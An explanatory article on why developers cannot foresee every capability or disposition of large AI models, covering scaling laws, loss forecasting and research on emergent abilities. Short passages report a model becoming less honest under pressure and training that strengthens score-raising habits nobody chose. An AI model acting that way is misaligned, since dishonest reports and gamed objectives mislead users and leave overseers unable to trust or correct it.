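# Unanticipated capabilities and dispositions in AI models

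## What developers know about a model before they release it

Unanticipated capabilities and dispositions are things that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or tends to do, that its developer did not foresee. They are mainly a concern with large general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants, and especially with "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Developers can predict fairly well how such a model will do overall at its training task, but are much less able to predict which particular things it will be able to do or how it will behave after release to the public, so a company could release a dangerous model without knowing it.

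### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages, which often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In the second stage, pretraining, a language model goes through the text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time and predicts each token from those before it. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how strongly its parts connect. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

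The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* demonstrates this by giving two versions of one small model the same message, in which someone who feels overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The base version only continues the text, which is all pretraining prepared it to do. The version with further training behaves like an assistant.

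This further training is the third stage, called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, for example of a mathematical answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Microsoft AI (2026) described the combination of data, training tasks, evaluations and safety tests behind its model MAI-Thinking-1 as an "empirical optimization loop". Its staff also red-teamed the model throughout development, attacking it to find weaknesses before release. In the last three stages, developers combine the model with filters, tools and an interface, release the product, and continue to monitor and update it.

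### Why abilities have to be measured

Ordinary software starts from a specification. A programmer who wants a payroll program to deduct tax writes a rule for doing so, and anyone can check the program by reading that rule. A general-purpose model contains no such readable rule for most of what it does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argued that modern AI's many capability-specific techniques, which make it look from afar like older software, mostly harness the results of a simpler and less interpretable process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. A model may learn to conjugate Finnish verbs because this helps it predict the next token, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. The practical way to find out is to ask it to conjugate some. Researchers can rarely find out from the weights,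 because they often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values it intends them to have, which it sets out in a published constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, reports at length on measurements of the model that training actually produced. One unwelcome finding was that the new model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Other findings required a judgement call. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel one.

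### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do with a good set-up and a good prompt, whether or not it normally does it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, gave a similar philosophical definition, roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They add that any test must specify both the questions and what counts as success. For example, testing whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries requires vases of known origin, and a test that used only vases from another dynasty would be little evidence of that ability.

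Harding and Sharadin also separate the model, which they identify with the mathematical function that its weights define, from everything around it. They treat the procedure for choosing each word, the hidden instructions and the filters as background conditions of the test. The same model can therefore fail under one set of conditions and pass under another. Elicitation is the work of finding conditions that draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Developers often do this with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to work in steps.

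The meaning of a test result depends heavily on how testers elicit a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation method is a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than differences between model versions did. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. When a model fails a test, its developer often cannot tell whether the capability is latent or absent.

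A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, as opposed to what it is able to do. Many researchers call this a "propensity". Two waiters may be equally knowledgeable, but when neither knows what is in the sauce, one may admit it while the other makes something up. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It can find the best allocation but still keeps producing unfair or inferior ones.

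They also show why the two need different mathematics. A standard model of test performance gives the probability of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's level of capability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More capability always helps. For a disposition, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, so that success requires θ to lie between a lower limit and an upper one:

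P = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ)),

with A a factor that sets the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both miss the best option, though neither need be bad at arithmetic. In their experiments, capabilities and dispositions together predicted performance better than either did alone. A developer that has measured only what its model can do has therefore measured part of what it needs to know.

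Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word of a message would have a low loss if, over a whole day, it gave high probability to the words its owner typed. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to this average, and a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.61. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, carries the same information. A downstream task is a test of a specific ability, such as adding up a restaurant bill, rather than of predicting text in general.

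### Four features of large models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper by researchers at Anthropic, centres on the gap between a model's loss and its performance on downstream tasks. It argues that four features distinguish large models.

The first is smooth general scaling. When developers increase a model's size, training data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) in the right proportions, its loss falls along a curve they can predict from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models. Models with lower loss tend to do better on many downstream tasks, on average. This makes large models an unusually low-risk research investment, because developers can predict the cost and, fairly well, the improvement.

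The second feature is abrupt specific scaling, in which performance on a single task can stay near zero through several sizes of model and then jump, as it did for arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where any one day is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such jumps, but under any interpretation, a forecast of average performance leaves performance on a particular task uncertain.

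The third feature is that inputs are open-ended. People can type anything, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to enter the input that brings it out. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on a use they considered improper, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring algorithm. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white ones. Both the model and COMPAS were poor predictors, but the model came close to a specialised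 tool at a task nobody had built it for, and it had a similar bias.

The fourth feature is that outputs are also open-ended, so a developer cannot predict what a model will produce even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, one assistant listed offences by other AI systems and got several details wrong. In the same study, the toxicity of generated text rose steadily with model size, so a model could produce more toxic text as it improved at prediction.

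This account dates from 2022, and the first feature now applies to a smaller share of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A scaling law for pretraining loss does not by itself predict the gains from either source.

### The argument in premises

The case for worrying about unforeseen abilities has four premises:

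1. A new model has some capabilities or dispositions that its developer did not foresee.
2. The developer's tests before release may not find them.
3. The developer, having found no sufficient reason to hold the model back, releases it in good faith.
4. Some of what the developer missed could be catastrophic.

If all four hold, a company can release a catastrophically dangerous model without knowing it. The closest published version is the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after deployment. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) repeats this formulation in its list of governance problems.

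Premise 1 can be true even if abilities grow gradually, because a gradual ability is still unforeseen if nobody thought to track it. It can also be true even if developers forecast loss almost perfectly. To refute it, a developer would need a forecast or an inventory covering every ability that matters.

The argument depends more on premise 2, since a surprise found in testing does no harm to the public. Premise 2 holds if the tests leave out the relevant task, or include it but elicit too little of what the model can do. Leaving out tasks is hard to avoid. *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that a general-purpose model might excel at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. But a developer only needs to test for the things that could do serious harm, so how far premise 2 holds depends on how well people can list those things and how hard they try to elicit them.

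Premise 3 depends partly on what developers do. It would be false if they withheld or restricted a model whenever they could not rule out danger. Several developers moved in that direction in 2025, when they released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But such precautions address dangers that someone has already thought of, and a filter for questions about pathogens does little about an ability that nobody anticipated.

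The fourth premise has the least direct evidence behind it. Most surprises are harmless or useful, so the premise holds only if developers miss one of the few that could cause a disaster. Someone must then find and use the capability, or the disposition must appear where it does damage, before the developer can react. Reacting is hardest with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and their developers cannot recall them. The premise claims only that a disaster is possible, and the probability may be small for any single release, but the risk accumulates over many releases. If, for illustration, each release had an independent 1% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 50 releases would be about 40%.

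Releasing a system known to be dangerous is a different problem from releasing one mistakenly believed to be safe, and it has different remedies. A company that knows of a danger can limit access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If a company knows of a danger and releases the system anyway, a regulator can ask what it knew and hold it liable. Neither remedy works well when the developer sincerely believes the model is safe. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which developers have said they will add safeguards or stop, also fail if tests underestimate what the model can do. The useful remedies for unrecognized dangers are better forecasts, better tests, and more caution when less is known about the model.

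### Four moments at which knowledge can fail

Before training, a developer has a scaling law, results from smaller models and a budget that may run to hundreds of millions of dollars. It commits the money based on a forecast of the model's loss. The smaller models are an imperfect guide to its other properties because many of the most surprising capabilities appear only at large scale, as Ganguli and colleagues warn.

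During training, the developer can examine checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from particular moments. It sees only the abilities it tests for, and only in the checkpoints it tests. Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise a score that captures only part of what the developer wants, so training can strengthen habits that happen to raise the score but that nobody chose.

Tests before release are a developer's last chance to find a problem before the public uses the model, but benchmark scores alone may give no reason to delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

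After a model is released, far more people try things with it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Customers also train the model further on their own data and connect it to new tools, so an assessment that was right on the day of release can go out of date. Developers revise their views of models' dispositions too. In 2026, after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

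## Why overall prediction error is predictable and single abilities are not

Before a large training run, the most dependable forecast a developer has is of the finished model's pretraining loss. Most such forecasts rest on a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

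L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can be sure how a sentence beginning "My sister's name is" will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of smaller training runs.

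Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between size and text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

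Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The three terms are 1.817, 0.357 and 0.356, which add up to a loss of 2.53. Training a model with Chinchilla's size and data takes 4,900 times as much compute. The first term stays the same, the other two shrink to 0.081 and 0.075, and the predicted loss is 1.97. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token, falls from 12.6 to 7.2.

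The original constants, before rounding, also give 2.53 for the small model, but 1.92 for the large one. Two fits to largely the same experiments therefore agree near the data but differ by about a tenth of the predicted improvement at 4,900 times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same pattern when they fitted the formula repeatedly to different samples of small runs. The curves matched near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because the estimates of E varied widely.

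Developers can still forecast loss well if they are careful. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the loss of two models from experiments that took 300 times less compute. The open research project Marin registered a loss forecast for its largest Delphi model in advance, also using 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for a smaller model in the series.

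Predictions of overall error are not always accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened. The regularity also depends on tuning models well and building them to a consistent recipe. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

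### How a smooth average hides a jump

Loss is an average, and an average can fall smoothly while some of its parts do not. If the text contains many kinds of task, and each kind i accounts for a share w_i of the tokens and has an average loss L_i, then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Suppose that the answers to three-digit sums make up one millionth of the text, and that the loss on them falls from 5 to 0.1 between one model and the next. The probability given to a typical correct token rises from 0.7% to 90%, so the new model is good at sums that the old one almost always got wrong. But the overall loss falls by only 4.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.000005. A forecast within 0.2% of a loss of 1.97 can be off by 0.004, which is 800 times as much, so the developer could not detect the new ability from the overall loss, even after training.

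This arithmetic shows only that single abilities can jump while the loss curve stays smooth. Ganguli and colleagues collected three examples of jumps that did happen. The best known is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion weights was right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the versions below 6 billion weights would have had little reason to expect 80%.

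The second example is Gopher's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The third is a series of Google models that wrote short programs. The share of programs that solved the problem hardly changed while model size grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when size doubled from 68 to 138 billion weights.

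These examples come from a few model sizes with wide gaps between them. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the results cannot show whether addition improved suddenly or steadily within that range. Researchers also dispute how much of the abruptness comes from the scoring method.

### From the probability of an answer to a test score

Rarity is not the only obstacle. Even a common and well-studied test can be hard to forecast, because its score is not a loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the conversion from one to the other in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models with up to 13 billion weights. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the compute behind a model and its score on that question. A correlation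 of 1 means that more compute always went with a higher score, and 0 means that there was no relationship. They repeated this at each step of the conversion:

1. The starting point is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
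2. Testers turn the logarithm back into an ordinary probability. This does not change the order of the models, so a correlation based on rank stays the same.
3. They divide this probability by the total for all the offered answers, which gives the right answer's share. Now only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
4. They mark the question correct if the right answer has the largest share. The correlations fell again.

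The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. The decline begins at the third step because the right answer's share of the probability, unlike its log-probability, also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers. Larger models usually give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, since they get better at recognising plausible answers.

Imagine a question that asks for the capital of Australia and offers four cities. Three models of increasing size might give these probabilities:

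| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Perth | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Log-probability of Canberra | −3.9 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Canberra's share of the four | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Marked | correct | wrong | correct |

The log-probability of Canberra rises almost evenly. The medium model gives Canberra five times the probability that the small one did, but it has also learned that people often write about Sydney, and it gets the question wrong. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a forecaster would need the trend for Sydney as well as Canberra. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, at any given probability for the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They also point out that a probability of 0.4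 on the right answer doesn't determine whether the model gets the question right. It does if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong answers, but not if all of it is on one of them.

Giving partial credit does not solve this. The Brier score does so according to how much probability the model put on each option, but it also depends on the wrong answers, and it was no easier to predict than the right answer's share of the probability. The fluctuations also don't simply cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on which wrong answer gains probability. Moving probability from Melbourne to Sydney may change the mark for a question, but moving it from Melbourne to Perth does not.

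Many forecasters therefore work with the log-probabilities and convert them to scores at the end. Marin does this because accuracy in its Delphi models stays near chance below about 10^21 operations, even while the probabilities improve smoothly. The early improvement is useful, but the developer still needs to know at what point it turns into correct answers. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues also covers only multiple-choice tests, so it does not establish how predictable success is at writing a working program or carrying out a long task.

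### How many single tasks follow a trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common the difficult cases are. It reanalyzes 46 tasks from experiments by Gadre and colleagues, who trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each task, Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether performance fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. A forecaster can extend a straight line to larger models with some confidence.

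Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 into five groups. In one group, larger models did worse. In the others, performance rose and fell, improved but with a lot of noise, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a separate project that used several of the same training datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one project and followed a clean trend in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they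 measured it on computer code.

The 39% figure is a poor guide to the share of abilities that would surprise the developer of a frontier model. All the models were small by current standards, and many of the tasks were probably too hard for them to show much of a trend. A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because its models were too similar in loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho warn that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects, and that better measurement may overcome the problem. Their result is still good evidence that a forecaster has to check each task for a trend before relying on it.

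### What averages and fixed training data restore

Gadre and colleagues had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. They agreed that single tasks can be hard to predict, but found that average error over a group of tasks fell steadily with loss:

Error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to smaller models. With 20 times less compute than the target model needed, they predicted its average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point.

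Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks were each typically off by five points, and the errors were independent, the forecast of their average would typically be off by only about 1.2. But the forecast of the average can be accurate even when the forecast for one task is badly wrong. If 16 of the forecasts were perfect and the last was off by 17 points, the average would be off by just one. The choice of tasks also made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model with 154 million weights beat guessing by at least ten points, which excluded any ability that appears only in large models.

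Single benchmarks become more predictable when developers hold the recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Apple, reported this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights, kept the mix of data and the number of tokens per weight constant, and left loss out of the calculation. Their formula goes directly from compute C to accuracy Q:

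−log Q = A/C^α

If ten times more compute halves the left-hand side, for example, a score of 50% would rise to 71% with ten times more compute and to 84% with a hundred times more. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing. On twelve benchmarks, with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest run in the fit, the predictions were wrong by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting loss first and then converting it to a score is less accurate, because the errors from the two steps add up.

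This is the best evidence here that single abilities can be predictable, but it has two limits. Krajewski and colleagues fitted each curve only to models that already scored at least five points better than guessing, so their method can show how quickly an ability will grow after that point, but not when it will first appear. Their forecasts also covered only a factor of 6.7, while researchers have forecast loss over a factor of 300.

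Starting from average loss may be part of the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the average discards useful detail about individual tokens, and that no single family of curves fits every task. It proposes a neural network that learns to forecast scores without assuming a particular curve. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, which was 44% lower than that of the usual curves. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not tested earlier scaling-law methods on harder reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

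Loss also predicts test performance better when the training data is fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to see what determines the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the right answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted the whole curve, while changing the model's size, architecture or tokenizer made little difference. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, even if they are built quite differently. Similarly, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that training runs that repeated the same text several times or used paraphrases of it all fell on a single curve of test performance against loss.

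*Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the "perplexity–capability correspondence". It allows a developer to choose between two designs by comparing their losses, without predicting what either model will be able to do. But it mainly applies to models straight after pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a model with 1 billion weights that differed only in weight decay, a setting that stops weights from growing too large. After further training on reasoning tasks, the version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. A lower loss also no longer guarantees better performance on a given task when a developer changes the training data.

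## Why some abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Test scores for such an ability stay close to random guessing through many sizes of model, then jump well above it past a certain scale. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the jump just by extending the smaller models' results.

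That paper includes 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Some are techniques rather than tasks. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not help until models had roughly 100 billion weights. The scale also differed between model families. Arithmetic began to improve sharply at 13 billion weights in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

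Flat scores across model sizes can mislead experts. Word in Context, for example, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it in the standard set-up. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the major changes they had suggested.

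The word "emergent" also has other meanings. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that in a broader sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, because developers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that jumps in test scores have little to do with emergence as complex-systems scientists use the term. The explanations below concern only the jumps.

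### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jump usually comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^10. The table shows the expected scores for ten-token and forty-token answers as p rises.

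| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Ten-token answers fully correct | Forty-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 67% |

A moderate rise in per-token accuracy, from 80% to 95%, raises the share of perfect ten-token answers from 11% to 60%. For forty-token answers, the share stays near zero until per-token accuracy is higher, then climbs steeply.

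Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo supported this in several ways. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and the curves became much smoother. They also tested the models on more questions and found that the smaller ones did better than chance. A shorter test can easily miss this, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, most ways of scoring produced no jumps.

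The team also produced apparent jumps on purpose by applying harsh scores to vision models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, vision researchers do not use such scores, and nobody had claimed that large vision models had emergent abilities. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda explained that the team wanted to show how a researcher could create a plot with such a jump by accident.

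Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even among small models whose scores were still close to random. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. (Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress in another way, since the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.)

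Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappear as completely as the 2023 paper suggests. Some of its smooth curves are on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The paper also used a strict criterion for a jump, requiring the difference between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the median difference between one model and the next. For four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, that ratio would be only 8.5. A few tasks, including translation from French to English, still show jumps when partly correct answers earn credit.

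They also object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If the right answer is 9724, a model that writes 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection matters less for forecasting, because a poor test of arithmetic can still give early warning that the ability is developing.

Averaging over questions can also hide progress. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. In an invented example, four models of increasing size score 30%, 40%, 34% and 60% on the easy half of a test, and 25%, 15%, 21% and 32% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 27.5%, 27.5%, 27.5% and 46%, so the average is flat across the first three models even though the scores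 on both halves change.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) related performance to pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. On four (the general-knowledge exam MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese and two sets of school mathematics problems), performance hardly improved until loss fell below a certain value, then rose quickly. At a given loss, model size often made little difference to performance, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found.

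Du and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the thresholds. They rescored the two exams using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, both of which change continuously, and the thresholds remained. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the scoring argument, but it does not show that every measure would show a threshold. A continuous measure can still bend sharply, and a different one might have shown steady progress.

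The thresholds are specific to the training data. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly on downstream tasks after a change in the data. They also describe how Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorised almost nothing from them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. Above it, they began to learn the facts. The change was sharp even when the researchers measured it by loss, so scoring cannot have caused it.

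### Chance between training runs

Both sides of this debate usually compare one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models of each size, varying only the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training.

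At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not, although they had the same design and training data. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

If the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one, a researcher who trains one of each has an 81% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. Those results would look like a sudden jump at a particular size, even though the chance of success rose steadily. Another researcher using different random seeds might see the jump at a different size.

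The ability still required a minimum model size. Models with a single layer added numbers of the lengths they had trained on perfectly, but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs didn't succeed until models were much larger. A developer that trained only one model near the minimum could easily conclude that models of that size couldn't learn the ability.

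Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced part of each with random weights and continued training, with 80 different restarts. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the versions of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. All 80 versions of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or above.

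Guessing earns 25% on this exam, so the lower group had failed even to answer in the right format. The split is therefore mainly evidence about learning a format, and weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. But the scoring did not create the split, because the loss on the exam questions also fell into separate groups. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across the 80 runs.

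In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit the training examples, the correct one, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one, based on word order. The larger models all learned to fit these examples, but on sentences where the rules give different answers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

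It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. Larger models succeeded more reliably in these experiments, so chance may matter little for abilities that are easy for a model of that size, but it could matter more for abilities the model can barely learn. A developer that trains a single, very expensive model cannot tell from it how likely the result was.

### What changes inside the model

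*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of sudden gains inside the model. In language models, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of influence. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, a model can use one head that links each token to the token before it and another that finds the earlier copy and reproduces what came next.

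One study tested five sizes of Pythia, a set of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models generally learned it earlier.

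At the time of the jump, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly over the text began concentrating it on the relevant tokens. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers took the checkpoint from just before the jump and forced some of its heads to use the later attention patterns, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Changing the 16 most important heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else needed for the task.

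They found the same on three more tasks. In one, a model has to work out who receives something. For example, the next word after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" should be "Anna".

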